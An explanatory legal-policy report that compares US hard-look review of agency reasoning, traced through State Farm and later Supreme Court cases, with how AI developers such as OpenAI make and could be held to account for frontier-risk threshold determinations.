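# Hard-look review and reasoned decision-making as a model for reviewing AI developers' risk determinations

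## What is a threshold call, and why compare it with an agency decision?

Hard-look review is a doctrine of US administrative law in which a court examines how a federal agency reached a decision. The court sets the decision aside if the agency overlooked something important or failed to explain its choice. It does not ask whether it would have decided the same way. Judges developed the doctrine for bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff know far more about toxicology than a judge can learn during a lawsuit.

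Companies that build advanced AI models also make expert judgments with large consequences for other people. Before releasing a model, a developer may have to make a threshold call, which is a decision about whether the model is capable enough to require stronger safeguards under the company's own rules. For example, the developer may have to judge how well the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Judging threshold calls by something like the hard-look test is a proposal, not current US law.

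### Safety frameworks and what a threshold triggers

A threshold call depends on a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer sets the capability levels that require stronger safeguards and describes those safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and a slightly different nine contained conditions for halting a release.

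The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the usual design as "if-then". If a model shows a capability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must satisfy itself that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it deploys the model or trains it further. The threshold call is the first judgment, about capability. If the developer decides that the model lacks the capability, it may never assess whether its safeguards are good enough.

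OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. A High finding requires OpenAI to have security controls, and to have safeguards against misuse before external release. A Critical finding requires these protections during development as well, regardless of release plans, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

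Competent evaluators could disagree about when assistance becomes "meaningful". Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the historical failure rates of components. According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers have no such history, so their risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do give often come from asking experts. METR found that xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, put much more weight on quantitative benchmarks than most other developers did. A threshold set as a test score leaves the developer less discretion, but somebody still has to judge whether the test measures the danger.

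### How a developer makes the call

OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail. Every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests before deployment. Each test is a proxy for a dangerous capability and has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the line. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of company leaders from several departments. The SAG then has a choice:

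- It can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards.
- It can find, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, that the model has not crossed it, and recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or red-teaming by experts who try to draw dangerous behavior out of the model.

The scores alone don't determine the finding. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes evidence about how reliable the tests are. OpenAI also treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to elicit them.

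In May 2026 OpenAI added a document for regulators, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework keeps the holistic standard and reports that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, which was then unreleased. After a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* replaced the provisional finding on September 1 with a positive one, the company's first at the Critical level.

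The SAG only advises. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel with authority to halt a release. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. In September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then advising the US government's AI testing center, would join the committee.

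These arrangements are still changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the SAG's role more loosely, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told the technology outlet TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added that the company had not said who made the August decision to slow Astra. A reviewer would need to know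 this to examine the reasons for the decision.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each area, its reasoning for the deployment decision and, for a model beyond the High threshold, information about the safeguards. Developers usually put such material in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize this material to protect intellectual property or safety. Fuller documents, including the reports to the SAG and the SAG's decision and reasoning, stay inside the company, though employees may ask for a summary.

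### Agencies, the APA and the standards of review

A federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is a government body, usually created by Congress through a statute, with power to make rules, decide cases or investigate violations in some field. Agencies must follow the statutes that give them their powers, and most must also follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Under the APA's default procedures, an agency making an ordinary rule must publish a proposal, accept public comments and explain the rule it finally adopts. Anyone harmed by an agency's action can usually challenge it in court, and section 706 of the act lists the grounds on which the court must set the action aside.

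How closely the court examines a decision depends on the standard of review. US law has several standards, which the table lists from most to least intrusive.

| Standard | The reviewer's question | Typical use in US law |
|---|---|---|
| De novo (fresh decision) | What is the right answer? | Questions of law; an agency's refusal to release documents under the Freedom of Information Act |
| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person accept this evidence as enough for this finding? | Findings after a formal hearing; Social Security disability claims |
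| Arbitrary-and-capricious | Did the agency consider what mattered, and does its explanation connect the facts to the choice? | Most agency rules and informal decisions |
| Rational basis | Could any legitimate reason support this? | Constitutional challenges to economic legislation |

The standards in the middle of the scale overlap more than a table suggests. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in 1984 that the substantial-evidence and arbitrary-and-capricious tests are the same when the issue is factual support. The arbitrary-and-capricious standard has also become stricter than its name suggests, mainly through the Supreme Court's 1983 State Farm decision, which lawyers associate with hard-look review. Rational basis, at the bottom of the scale, is far more lenient. Under it, a court will uphold a law on a ground that nobody mentioned when the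 legislature passed it, even if the legislature gave no reason, whereas an agency has to defend its decision on the reasons it actually gave.

Suppose a regulator or an outside auditor could review a developer's finding that a model falls short of the High threshold in biology. Under de novo review, the reviewer would in effect make the threshold call again, and would need its own biologists and its own access to the model. Under the substantial-evidence standard, it would read the test results and ask whether a reasonable expert could accept them as enough. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, it would also examine the developer's reasoning, asking whether the developer dealt with a red-team result that pointed the other way, or why it discounted a test it had relied on for the previous model. Under rational-basis review, it would accept almost any finding. The arbitrary-and-capricious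 standard is attractive for a practical reason: it makes review more than a formality without requiring the reviewer to know as much as the developer.

### The case for the comparison, and the case against

Agency decisions and threshold calls are both discretionary judgments that experts make under uncertainty, knowing more than anyone who might check their work. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes administrative law as a response to two problems. One is "information asymmetry": an agency understands its field better than the legislature that created it and the courts that oversee it. The other is "preference divergence", when an agency drifts from its public purpose because of internal pressures or because the industry it regulates has captured it. Courts deal with these problems by checking the agency's process, since a judge can tell whether the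 agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence even without knowing whether its decision was correct.

Caputo writes about delegating governance tasks to AI systems and does not propose hard-look review of developers, but the two problems he identifies apply to developers too. A developer knows its model better than any outsider does, and it has a commercial interest in finding that the model has not crossed a threshold, because the opposite finding can delay a release or restrict who may use the product. A larger literature, including the 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note *Machine Rulemaking*, addresses whether agencies can satisfy the APA when they use AI. That is a separate question from whether a developer's decision about its own model could face a similar test.

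The main difference is that an agency acts under a statute and for the public, and a developer does neither. Congress defines the purpose of an agency's powers, and the statute supplies most of the relevant factors that the agency must weigh. A court can therefore hold the agency to instructions that somebody else wrote. A developer writes its own framework and may lawfully care about revenue. OpenAI's operating company is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, but OpenAI chose that mission itself.

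A developer can also change the rules a reviewer would judge it by. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends amendments to the framework and the leadership decides on them. The company has also reserved the option to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, on conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. California now requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework, which makes their promises firmer but still lets them choose their thresholds.

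The difference bears on whether a developer owes anyone reasons. Agencies explain their decisions partly because they can use state power to forbid a product or fine the firm that sells it, whereas a company that releases a model coerces nobody. But the people who would suffer from a mistaken threshold call never agreed to run the risk, and the risk is large by the developer's own account. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is a good argument for requiring reasons from somebody, but it does not show that a court should hear them, or that a company with a product to sell deserves the deference that judges give to an agency Congress chose.

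No US court now reviews threshold calls the way courts review agency decisions, because the APA applies to authorities of the US government and a private developer is not one. Someone injured by a model's misuse might sue the developer for negligence, but the court would ask whether the company breached a duty and caused the injury. The reasoning behind the threshold call would at most be part of the evidence.

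## What must an agency show under hard-look review?

Most of the law on what counts as adequate reasoning by a federal agency goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The Court set out four grounds on which a court will normally find an agency's decision arbitrary. It then held that a safety agency had acted arbitrarily when it withdrew a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency had expertise and a good deal of data, but it lost because its explanation left things out.

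### The rule and its withdrawal

In 1966 Congress directed the Secretary of Transportation to issue car safety standards that were practicable and would "meet the need for motor vehicle safety". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote the standards on the Secretary's behalf. The first standard, in 1967, required car makers to install seatbelts, but too few people wore them. The government then turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. The two kinds were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which stay fastened to the door and close around the passenger.

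The government went back and forth on passive restraints for more than a decade and issued about 60 notices. In 1976 one Secretary suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. His successor brought it back in 1977, starting with large cars in model year 1982, and let each manufacturer choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA estimated at the time that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

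In 1981, with a new president in office and the car industry in difficulty, NHTSA withdrew the requirement before it took effect. The agency still thought the technology worked, but the manufacturers' plans had changed. In 1977 NHTSA had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% would have automatic belts. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts and leave them off for good. Reattaching a belt would take effort, which was the reason people failed to use ordinary belts. NHTSA concluded that it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point increase in belt use. The requirement would cost about $1 billion, and the agency feared that people who had paid for useless belts would turn against safety regulation in general.

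State Farm and other insurers challenged the withdrawal, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them. Belt use had to rise by 13 percentage points for the benefits to justify the cost, and the court found "not one iota" of evidence that the increase would be smaller.

### The four grounds

The Supreme Court first had to decide how strictly to review NHTSA's reasons. It rejected the car makers' argument that withdrawing a rule is like never having made one and so deserves little scrutiny, partly because the 1966 statute treated orders revoking a standard in the same way as orders establishing one. The Court also reasoned that an existing rule reflects the agency's own informed judgment about how to carry out the law, and that an agency abandoning that judgment should explain why. It refused the Department of Transportation's request for something close to rational-basis review,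 the lenient test for legislation, because an agency does not get the same presumption in its favor as Congress. But it also held that the appeals court was wrong to demand especially convincing reasons because Congress seemed to favor passive restraints.

That left the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Under it, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its action, including a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Normally, a court will find a rule arbitrary if the agency:

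- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
- made a decision so implausible that neither a difference in view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

The first ground depends on the statute. The second and third require the court to compare the agency's explanation with the problem and the evidence, which it can often do without deciding who is right about the science. Only the fourth concerns the result itself, and it covers extreme cases.

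The Court described this review as narrow. Judges may not substitute their judgment for the agency's, and they should uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if they can reasonably follow how the agency reached it. But they may not fill a gap with a reason the agency never gave.

### What NHTSA left out

NHTSA's clearest failure was not considering an airbags-only requirement. The old rule allowed either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and the agency had found a fault in detachable automatic belts, which at most justified no longer accepting them. In its October 1981 analysis, NHTSA repeated that the basic airbag technology was sound and effective. Yet its explanation for withdrawing the rule never discussed requiring airbags alone.

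The government and the industry later told the Court about problems with such a requirement, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. The justices refused to consider these arguments because NHTSA had not relied on them in making its decision. The manufacturers' preference for belts was no excuse either. The Court observed that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost (Bolinder 2026, *Dodging Chevron's Redux*).

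The ruling does not require an agency to discuss every alternative a critic can imagine. NHTSA had to discuss airbags because they were already an approved way of meeting its own rule, and because it had judged them effective and worth their cost only four years earlier. The closest parallel for a threshold call would be a developer that rejected one safeguard as unworkable and ignored another listed in its own framework. A developer that failed to consider an outsider's novel proposal would be in a much stronger position.

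The second failure concerned detachable belts, and the Supreme Court called it a closer issue than the first. NHTSA had data from cars already on the road. Volkswagen had sold about 350,000 Rabbits with automatic belts, and surveys found that 84% of their drivers used the belts, compared with 34% in Rabbits with manual ones. Two groups of Chevettes showed a similar difference. NHTSA discounted these figures because the cars had ignition interlocks, which discouraged people from detaching the belts, and because the buyers were not typical drivers. The justices accepted this reasoning, although General Motors had removed the interlock from the 1980 Chevettes and belt use in those cars was still 70%. They said a court should be most hesitant to interfere with questions such as whether a field study applies to the whole country.

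Once NHTSA had set the field data aside, however, it had no reliable evidence in either direction, and it had ignored a reason to expect belt use to increase. A driver with manual belts has to buckle up on every trip, but a driver who has detached an automatic belt has to reconnect it only once, and it then works until somebody detaches it again. The inertia that keeps people from using manual belts would therefore keep automatic belts in use. According to the agency's own surveys, most people who went without belts forgot them or found them a bother, and between 20% and 50% of motorists wore them at least sometimes. The Court thought these occasional users might well start wearing belts much more often. It left that question to NHTSA but required the agency to address it.

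NHTSA's third failure was its treatment of belts that do not detach. A "continuous" belt stays attached to the car but can spool out far enough for a passenger to escape after a crash. NHTSA had grouped this design with the ignition interlock as "use-compelling features" and rejected both, saying that people would fear being trapped and that the public would object. But in 1978 the agency had approved a continuous belt made by General Motors and had found no serious problem with getting out of it. The public had hated the interlock because it stopped the car from starting, which a continuous belt does not do. NHTSA could change its view of these belts, but it had to explain why.

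The Court did not match each failure to one of the four grounds. NHTSA's silence about airbags and its neglect of inertia fit the second ground most clearly. For the continuous belt, the justices relied on the more general requirement of a rational connection between facts and choice. They did not fault NHTSA for considering an improper factor. They said the agency was right to look at costs, although Congress had meant safety to come first.

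### Uncertainty, and what the agency could still decide

The Supreme Court accepted part of the argument by NHTSA's defenders that "substantial uncertainty" about whether a rule will work is reason enough to withdraw it. Data often fail to settle a regulatory question, and an agency then has to use its judgment. It may withdraw a rule without direct evidence for its conclusion, but it may not merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty." It must explain the evidence it has and how that evidence leads to its choice. Generally, it must also explain why it acted before looking for more evidence. The appeals court had gone further and ruled that the decision could stand only if NHTSA had a good reason for not seeking more evidence.

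If a similar test applied to threshold decisions, which no current law requires, a developer could not defend a finding just by saying that its tests were inconclusive. It would have to explain what the results suggested, why it discounted the worrying ones, and why it decided before running a study that might have settled the matter. A developer would also have to explain a cautious finding, because the standard of review in *State Farm* did not depend on whether the agency was adding or removing regulation. In August 2026, OpenAI treated uncertainty about its model Astra as a reason for more protection, and under this test it would have to explain that choice too.

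The insurers' victory did not bring the airbag requirement into force. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA, which could do any of several things. It could:

- conclude, after considering inertia, that detachable belts would not raise belt use enough;
- reject continuous belts or an airbags-only rule for reasons it explained;
- weigh the costs again in light of its new findings; or
- suspend or delay the requirement while it studied the alternatives.

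On the last point, the justices said that NHTSA had enough justification to suspend the rule, though not to abolish it. A reviewer can therefore reject a decision without imposing the opposite one. If the decision is a developer's finding about whether a model crosses a risk threshold, the reviewer might order the developer to reconsider it while interim safeguards stay in place, though someone would first have to give the reviewer that power.

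All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it rejected airbags and continuous belts, since its own rule had approved both. They split five to four on detachable belts, with Justice William Rehnquist writing a partial dissent for the four. He thought NHTSA's explanation was "by no means a model" but good enough. The agency had acknowledged that belt use would probably rise a little and concluded that the increase would not justify the cost. He also wrote that the agency could reasonably give little weight to a study of people who had chosen to buy cars with automatic belts and an interlock.

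Rehnquist also noted that NHTSA's view had changed after a presidential election, which the majority had not mentioned. He considered a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits, as long as the agency stays within the limits set by Congress. Bolinder agrees with Rehnquist about the detachable belts and sums up the Court's ruling as "right test; wrong result". He thinks a court should strike down an agency's decision only if it is irrational, unexplained or malicious, and that NHTSA's decision on those belts was none of these.

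Rehnquist's argument is harder to apply to a private company. Voters can replace an administration that loosened a safety rule, but they don't choose who runs an AI developer. New management therefore could not claim democratic approval for treating risks less seriously than its predecessors did.

### When an agency changes its position

NHTSA had reversed itself, and the Court said an agency that changes course must supply a "reasoned analysis" beyond what it might have to provide if it had never acted. Lower courts disagreed about how much more analysis this required. If an agency needs better reasons for a new policy than it needed for the old one, its early decisions become hard to undo even when they were poor.

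The Supreme Court settled this question in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), a case about swearing on television. Federal law prohibits indecent broadcasts, but for years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had tolerated isolated expletives that were not meant literally. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards, the FCC announced that a single use could be indecent. It later applied the new policy to two earlier Fox broadcasts but imposed no penalty. A federal appeals court in New York set the decision aside, partly because it read *State Farm* to require a more substantial explanation when an agency changes a policy.

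The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It found nothing in the APA that subjects every policy change to stricter review. An agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position, and it must have good reasons for the new policy. It does not have to persuade a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. It must do more in some cases, such as when the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

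The FCC met this test because it openly said that its approach was new, disowned its earlier rulings, and gave reasons for the change. It reasoned that an expletive offends because of its sexual meaning even when the speaker doesn't mean it literally, that exempting single expletives would probably lead to more of them, and that new technology had made it easier for broadcasters to bleep words out. The broadcasters objected that the FCC had no studies showing that a single expletive harms children. The majority did not require any, because it thought it enough to know that children imitate what they see and hear.

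*Fox* can look more lenient about evidence than *State Farm*. Bolinder reconciles the two by asking whether the agency could have obtained the missing data. A court may fault an agency for ignoring data it could have obtained, but cannot demand data that nobody can get. An AI developer, for example, could run another trial of how much a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work, but it could not run a realistic trial of a biological attack.

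The change-in-position doctrine took its current form in the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). Since 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required e-cigarette makers to get its authorization, which it could grant only if a product was "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Between 2018 and 2020 the agency described what applicants should submit, in guidance documents and at public meetings. More than 500 companies applied, and in its first wave of decisions the FDA refused about 1.2 million products from some 320 applicants. Two makers of flavored liquids sued, and a federal appeals court in New Orleans agreed that the FDA had invited one kind of application and then demanded another. The appeals court called this a "regulatory switcheroo", Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*.

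The Supreme Court reduced the doctrine to two questions. Did the agency change its existing policy? If so, did it show that it was aware of the change and offer good reasons for it, while taking account of any serious reliance on the old policy? On three of the four issues in the case, the justices unanimously found no change:

- **Scientific evidence.** The companies said that the FDA had promised flexibility and then insisted on randomized trials or studies that follow the same people over time. The justices found that the agency had never committed itself to a minimum. It had said that it would consider other evidence if the evidence was rigorous, and it found that the companies' evidence was not.
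- **Comparisons.** The FDA had let applicants choose which products to compare with their own, and it later faulted these companies for not showing benefits over tobacco-flavored products. The Court saw this as a natural consequence of the agency's earlier warnings that sweet and fruity flavors attract the young.
- **Type of device.** In 2020 the FDA had said that it would concentrate enforcement on cartridge-based products, which these companies did not make. The Court held that this was no promise to approve other types. Even if the FDA had changed its position, it had a good reason, because young users had moved on to flavored disposable devices.

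The fourth issue was the companies' marketing plans, which the FDA had called critical but then declined to read "for the sake of efficiency". The FDA did not ask the justices to overturn the appeals court's finding that this was an error, and they sent the case back for that court to reconsider whether the error was harmless.

The ruling on scientific evidence shows how vagueness can protect a decision-maker. The Supreme Court conceded that applicants may have expected a less demanding standard of proof. It still found that the FDA had not changed its position, because the agency's guidance was so noncommittal that it hardly took one. An internal FDA memorandum from July 2021 had called the absence of the two favored kinds of study a "fatal flaw". The FDA said it had not used the memorandum to decide applications, and the Court accepted this because the companies had not made a strong showing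 of bad faith.

A developer could benefit from vagueness in the same way if a reviewer applied this doctrine to threshold calls. OpenAI promises a "holistic judgment" in its framework, which is consistent with almost any finding. A test score chosen in advance is a firmer commitment because an outsider can see when the developer departs from it. A reviewer who relied on this doctrine alone could therefore penalize the companies that made the clearest promises. It might also be unwise to presume that a company keeps proper internal procedures, as the Court presumed of the FDA.

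The Court also left open whether the doctrine covers non-binding guidance. Because both sides in *White Lion* had assumed that it did, the justices did too, "without deciding". They noted that they had traditionally applied the doctrine to positions agencies took in more formal settings. The one exception they mentioned was a 2020 case about a policy statement that set up a standardized review process, much like the process for deciding individual cases. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* lists this among the significant issues the decision did not resolve.

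The open question affects the comparison with AI developers because a voluntary safety framework is more like guidance than like a regulation. But a framework such as OpenAI's sets up a regular process for reviewing each model, which brings it closer to the 2020 exception, and California's compliance requirement makes frameworks more binding than ordinary guidance. A law that extended the doctrine to developers would have to settle this question explicitly.

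### Does the APA's text support this?

Section 706 of the APA tells courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The statute does not define these words or include the four grounds of *State Farm*. Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, warns in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) that the Supreme Court could overrule *State Farm* on this basis. He wants to keep the doctrine but thinks the case against it is good.

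Pierce's argument begins with an opinion Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2008 as an appeals court judge. Since 1973, courts in Washington had required agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a proposed rule so the public could comment on them. Kavanaugh accepted that the precedents bound him but wrote that this requirement had a "shaky legal foundation". The APA's rulemaking steps do not mention disclosing studies, and in 1978 the Supreme Court had told judges to stop adding procedures of their own. Pierce believes the same reasoning would work against *State Farm*. Kavanaugh is now one of six justices, all appointed by Republican presidents, who emphasize a statute's text.

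But Kavanaugh was criticizing a procedure that judges had added to the APA's rulemaking steps, whereas *State Farm* interprets words in the statute. When the car industry raised the 1978 decision in *State Farm* itself, the justices replied that they were not requiring NHTSA to follow any particular procedure, only to consider an option already in its own rule.

Pierce's historical evidence is a bigger problem for the doctrine. He argues that when Congress passed the APA in 1946, the latest Supreme Court decision to define and apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test was *Pacific States Box & Basket Co. v. White* (1935). Oregon's agriculture department had ordered growers to sell raspberries and strawberries in "hallocks", which are shallow rectangular boxes. A California company that made metal-rimmed cups complained that the order was arbitrary and shut it out of the Oregon market.

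Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Supreme Court, upheld the order without asking why Oregon had chosen hallocks, and supplied possible reasons himself. Buyers familiar with hallocks might be harder to cheat, and a shallow box might "conceivably" protect soft fruit better than a deep cup. If any reasonably conceivable facts would justify the order, the Court would presume they existed unless the company proved otherwise. The agency did not have to make findings, because the Oregon statute did not require any. Judges applying this test to NHTSA's withdrawal of the seatbelt rule could have thought up a reason for rejecting airbags and ended the case there.

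*Pacific States Box* is weaker evidence about the APA than Pierce suggests, however. The company was challenging a state order under the US Constitution, and Brandeis applied the presumption that protects state legislation rather than interpreting a federal statute on the review of federal agencies. Bolinder has collected cases that did involve such statutes, including two from 1936, and they show somewhat more demanding review. In one of the 1936 cases, the Court said it would accept a federal official's findings of fact unless they were arbitrary, capricious or "unsupported by evidence". In the other, Justice Benjamin Cardozo upheld accounting rules for telephone companies after working through the objections one by one. He wrote that a court should intervene only when a decision looks like "the expression of a whim rather than an exercise of judgment".

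Bolinder concludes that the *State Farm* test fits the APA as long as courts apply it lightly. His cases support a light test better than a demanding one. Cardozo looked for a rational basis for each accounting rule, but he did not fault the agency for failing to discuss an alternative. The APA's instruction that courts review "the whole record" also gives the doctrine some support, since judges would have little use for a record if any imaginable fact could save a decision. But that instruction applies to all the grounds in section 706, and some of them would require a record anyway.

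Pierce defends the doctrine on practical grounds. He argues that new presidents used to adjust their predecessors' policies but now try to reverse them. He cites a study of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court. The government used to change its legal position there about once every two years, but more recently it did so as many as 20 times in three years. Pierce believes the damage to society and the economy would be severe if every administration succeeded in undoing the last one's work. Courts can prevent this by allowing a major change only when the government supports it with reasons and evidence. He would apply the same duty to the president, whom the APA does not cover.

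The study Pierce cites counts positions taken in court, so it is only indirect evidence about regulations. His argument also explains why a country might want hard-look review but does not show that Congress enacted it in 1946. That gap would matter less for AI developers. A legislature that wanted similar review of threshold calls would have to pass a new law anyway, and it could write the four grounds into that law. The legislature would also need a different practical argument, because elections do not cause developers to reverse their policies. A more relevant danger is that a company will relax its standards when a competitor is about to release a better model.

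## How far do courts defer to expert judgment about uncertain risks?

Under *State Farm*, an agency that decides without firm data must explain how the evidence it has led to its choice. But a judge who cannot follow the science may not be able to tell whether a confident explanation is sound. Judges were arguing about this problem by the 1970s, and courts still review some technical judgments closely and others barely at all.

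### Bazelon and Leventhal on leaded gasoline

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in stages. The Clean Air Act let the agency control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Nobody could isolate the harm from lead in gasoline, because people also took in lead from food, water and old paint. The EPA relied on measurements of blood lead levels, studies suggesting that lead in the air raised those levels, and a hypothesis that children swallowed lead in street dust.

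Manufacturers of lead additives sued, and the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, read "will endanger" to cover a significant risk of harm as well as proven harm. He wrote that the court would "not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where Congress had written a precautionary law and the evidence was at the frontier of knowledge. He still reviewed the studies at length, because he thought the court had to work harder to understand a more technical case.

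David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal both voted with Wright, but they disagreed about whether judges should read the studies themselves. Bazelon called it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He wanted courts to insist on procedures that made the agency expose its reasoning to scientists and the public, who could find the errors that judges would miss. Leventhal replied that Congress had told courts to check whether agencies act reasonably, and that judges must learn enough of the technical background to do so. He accepted that this review was modest, but he would have preferred no review to "a charade" in which judges approved decisions they did not understand.

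Bazelon's approach might miss a bad inference that an agency draws from excellent hearings, while Leventhal's depends on judges knowing when they have understood enough. The Supreme Court largely ruled out Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), which reversed one of his opinions and rejected court-made procedures. *State Farm* is closer to Leventhal's approach, since the justices examined surveys of seatbelt use themselves.

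A legislature designing review of developers' decisions about whether a model crosses a risk threshold could require outside testing and written responses to critics, and also let a reviewer examine the developer's reasoning. *Vermont Yankee* would not prevent this, because it limits only what courts may add to the APA's procedures. Bazelon's objection that judges lack technical expertise would also be much weaker if the reviewer employed biologists and security researchers.

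### Zero release from nuclear waste

The Supreme Court made its most deferential statement about scientific predictions in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), less than three weeks before it decided *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider environmental effects before licensing a reactor. To avoid arguing about uranium mining and waste disposal in every case, it put standard figures for the whole fuel cycle in a table that its licensing boards had to use. For long-term storage of the most dangerous waste, the Commission assumed that nothing would escape once the waste was sealed in an underground salt bed, although no such repository existed.

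In another opinion by Bazelon, the appeals court in Washington held the rule invalid because it kept the licensing boards from considering how uncertain the zero figure was. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

The Commission had been open about how it might be wrong. It explained that water could enter the repository after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging. It thought this unlikely, and noted that salt tends to close up around some kinds of breach. It called the evidence that a suitable site could be found "tentative but favorable", and referred readers to more detailed staff studies.

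Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons why this was enough:

- **Limited purpose.** The boards used the figure only to license individual reactors. The Commission was not choosing a waste site, and it had concluded that the uncertainty was too small to change any single licensing decision.
- **Caution elsewhere.** The table overstated other releases. For example, the Commission assumed that all the volatile radioactive material in spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the repository, so it regarded the table as a whole as pessimistic.
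- **Expert prediction.** The Commission was making predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

O'Connor did not rely only on the last reason, which government lawyers like to quote. She had already concluded that the Commission had disclosed the risks and explained why they did not matter for the decision at hand. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because gas that escapes before a repository closes is a different hazard from waste that leaks centuries later, and overstating one does not neatly offset understating the other.

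### Two recent cases at opposite ends

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices suspended an air pollution plan because of a gap in the EPA's explanation. The agency had written a single plan for 23 states whose ozone pollution drifted into other states. It set the required controls by finding the point at which further spending would achieve little more across the group. During the comment period, critics warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, lower courts had put the plan on hold for 12 of the 23. The EPA pointed to a clause that kept the plan in force for the remaining states if some left, but the majority found that the agency had never explained why the same controls would still make sense.

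Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting for four justices, replied that the commenters had barely raised the point and that the EPA's method probably did not depend on how many states took part. The majority seemed not to need any atmospheric chemistry to see that the EPA had left a question unanswered. But if Barrett was right about the method, the question did not need much of an answer, and a judge could know that only by understanding the method, which was Leventhal's point. The Court also decided only that the challengers would probably win, and did not reach a final judgment on the plan.

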